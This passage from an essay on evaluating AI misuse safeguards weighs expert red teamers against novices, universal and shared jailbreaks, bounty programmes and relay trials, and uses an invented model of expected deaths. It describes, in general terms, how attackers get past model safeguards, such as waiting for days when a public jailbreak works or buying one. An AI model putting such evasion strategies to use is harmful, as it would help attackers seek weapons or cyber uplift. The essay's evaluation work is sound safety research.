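*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024), from the American policy institute IAPS, argues for simulating attackers who are well resourced, persistent and highly motivated. If such testers fail, that is evidence that nearly everyone else would fail too. Expert testing is also easier to repeat. A company can ask a handful of contractors to attack each new model, whereas recruiting dozens of novices every few weeks would be slow and would show dangerous answers to people who have no other reason to see them.

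Expert red teamers nearly always succeed. If they find a universal jailbreak in every system, their success does not show whether a release is dangerous or acceptable, and the developer has to rely on how long they took. To infer a novice's time from an expert's, the developer needs the ratio between them, which is unknown. A developer could estimate it by giving both groups the same requests and safeguards, preferably on a system weak enough for some novices to succeed. No published study of weapons-related safeguards seems to have done this.

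Hired experts are not always an upper limit on what attackers can find, since five contractors may miss a jailbreak that one of several thousand hobbyists finds. This is the main argument for keeping a bounty open after release. Automated attackers at Anthropic already match the best human bounty entries. A novice with comparable software would no longer search like a novice, which weakens the distinction between novices and experts.

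On balance, experts seem the better choice for testing the safeguards themselves. Tests with experts err on the side of overstating the risk, and a developer can correct for that if it learns how much slower novices are. The developer can't correct a novice trial for a jailbreak that the participants never came across.

### How sharing changes the choice

The invented case in the previous section gave 16 expected deaths a year for novices who evade safeguards unaided and 93 for an expert with his own universal jailbreak. How often a shared jailbreak works determines which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose it works only on some days, and on the others the novice again loses half a day per request.

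| Share of days on which a shared jailbreak works | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| **None** | 16 |
| **10%** | 21 |
| **20%** | 27 |
| **50%** | 49 |
| **All** | 100 |

Anthropic's forecast of at most one day in every five to ten corresponds to the 10% and 20% rows. In those rows the novice test is too low by a quarter to two-fifths and the expert test is three to four times too high, so relying on the expert figure alone would raise a false alarm. If shared jailbreaks worked half of the time, the novice test would be too low by a factor of three.

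So the developer needs to know how often jailbreaks are available. Only experts and bounty programmes can find this out, although they may miss jailbreaks that people share privately. Like the formula, the table also assumes that the novice needs steady help.

A novice with a universal jailbreak in Clymer and colleagues' strict sense is in the same position as a participant in an ordinary uplift trial, so a developer that has run such a trial needs no relay. The relay is worth running for worse jailbreaks, where nobody can predict how well novices will cope with the errors. It should include several jailbreaks, because the result of a trial with a single weak one, like Anthropic's in 2025, may depend more on that jailbreak than on the effect of sharing. To test patches when jailbreaks are rare, Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of one that works, giving them to different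 testers and seeing how quickly patching stops each of them.

### How the domain and the attacker's training change it

In biology, where safeguards are strongest, unaided novices will mostly fail, so developers learn more from testing with experts and relays. In other areas, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to get past the safeguards. A novice trial would be informative there because some novices would succeed and their times would vary.

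Cyber attacks are an exception, for a different reason. An attacker who needs five answers in one afternoon can wait for a day when a public jailbreak works. Even if only a tenth of days are like that, he will almost certainly get one within 60 days. The test should therefore measure the shortest time in which anyone gets a useful answer, and the tester should be an experienced hacker, since experienced hackers are among the people who attack real systems.

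The choice of testers in biology also changes when the attackers are trained. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced team, and such a team can hire a jailbreaker or buy access. Testers with a novice's $30,000 are then no longer a cautious stand-in for the attackers, however good they are at jailbreaking, because the attackers may have far more money and time. The developer would need expert red teamers with a larger budget who work alongside biologists, as a real group would.

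A relay could also use biologists instead of novices. An expert red teamer would supply the jailbreak, and people with doctorates in a neighbouring field would use it for a few weeks on a harmless task of similar difficulty. One comparison group would have the internet and another would have an unrestricted model. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak reduced the quality of answers so much that it was useless to novices, but until someone publishes one, that is weak evidence about biologists, who can often notice when a jailbreak has damaged an answer.
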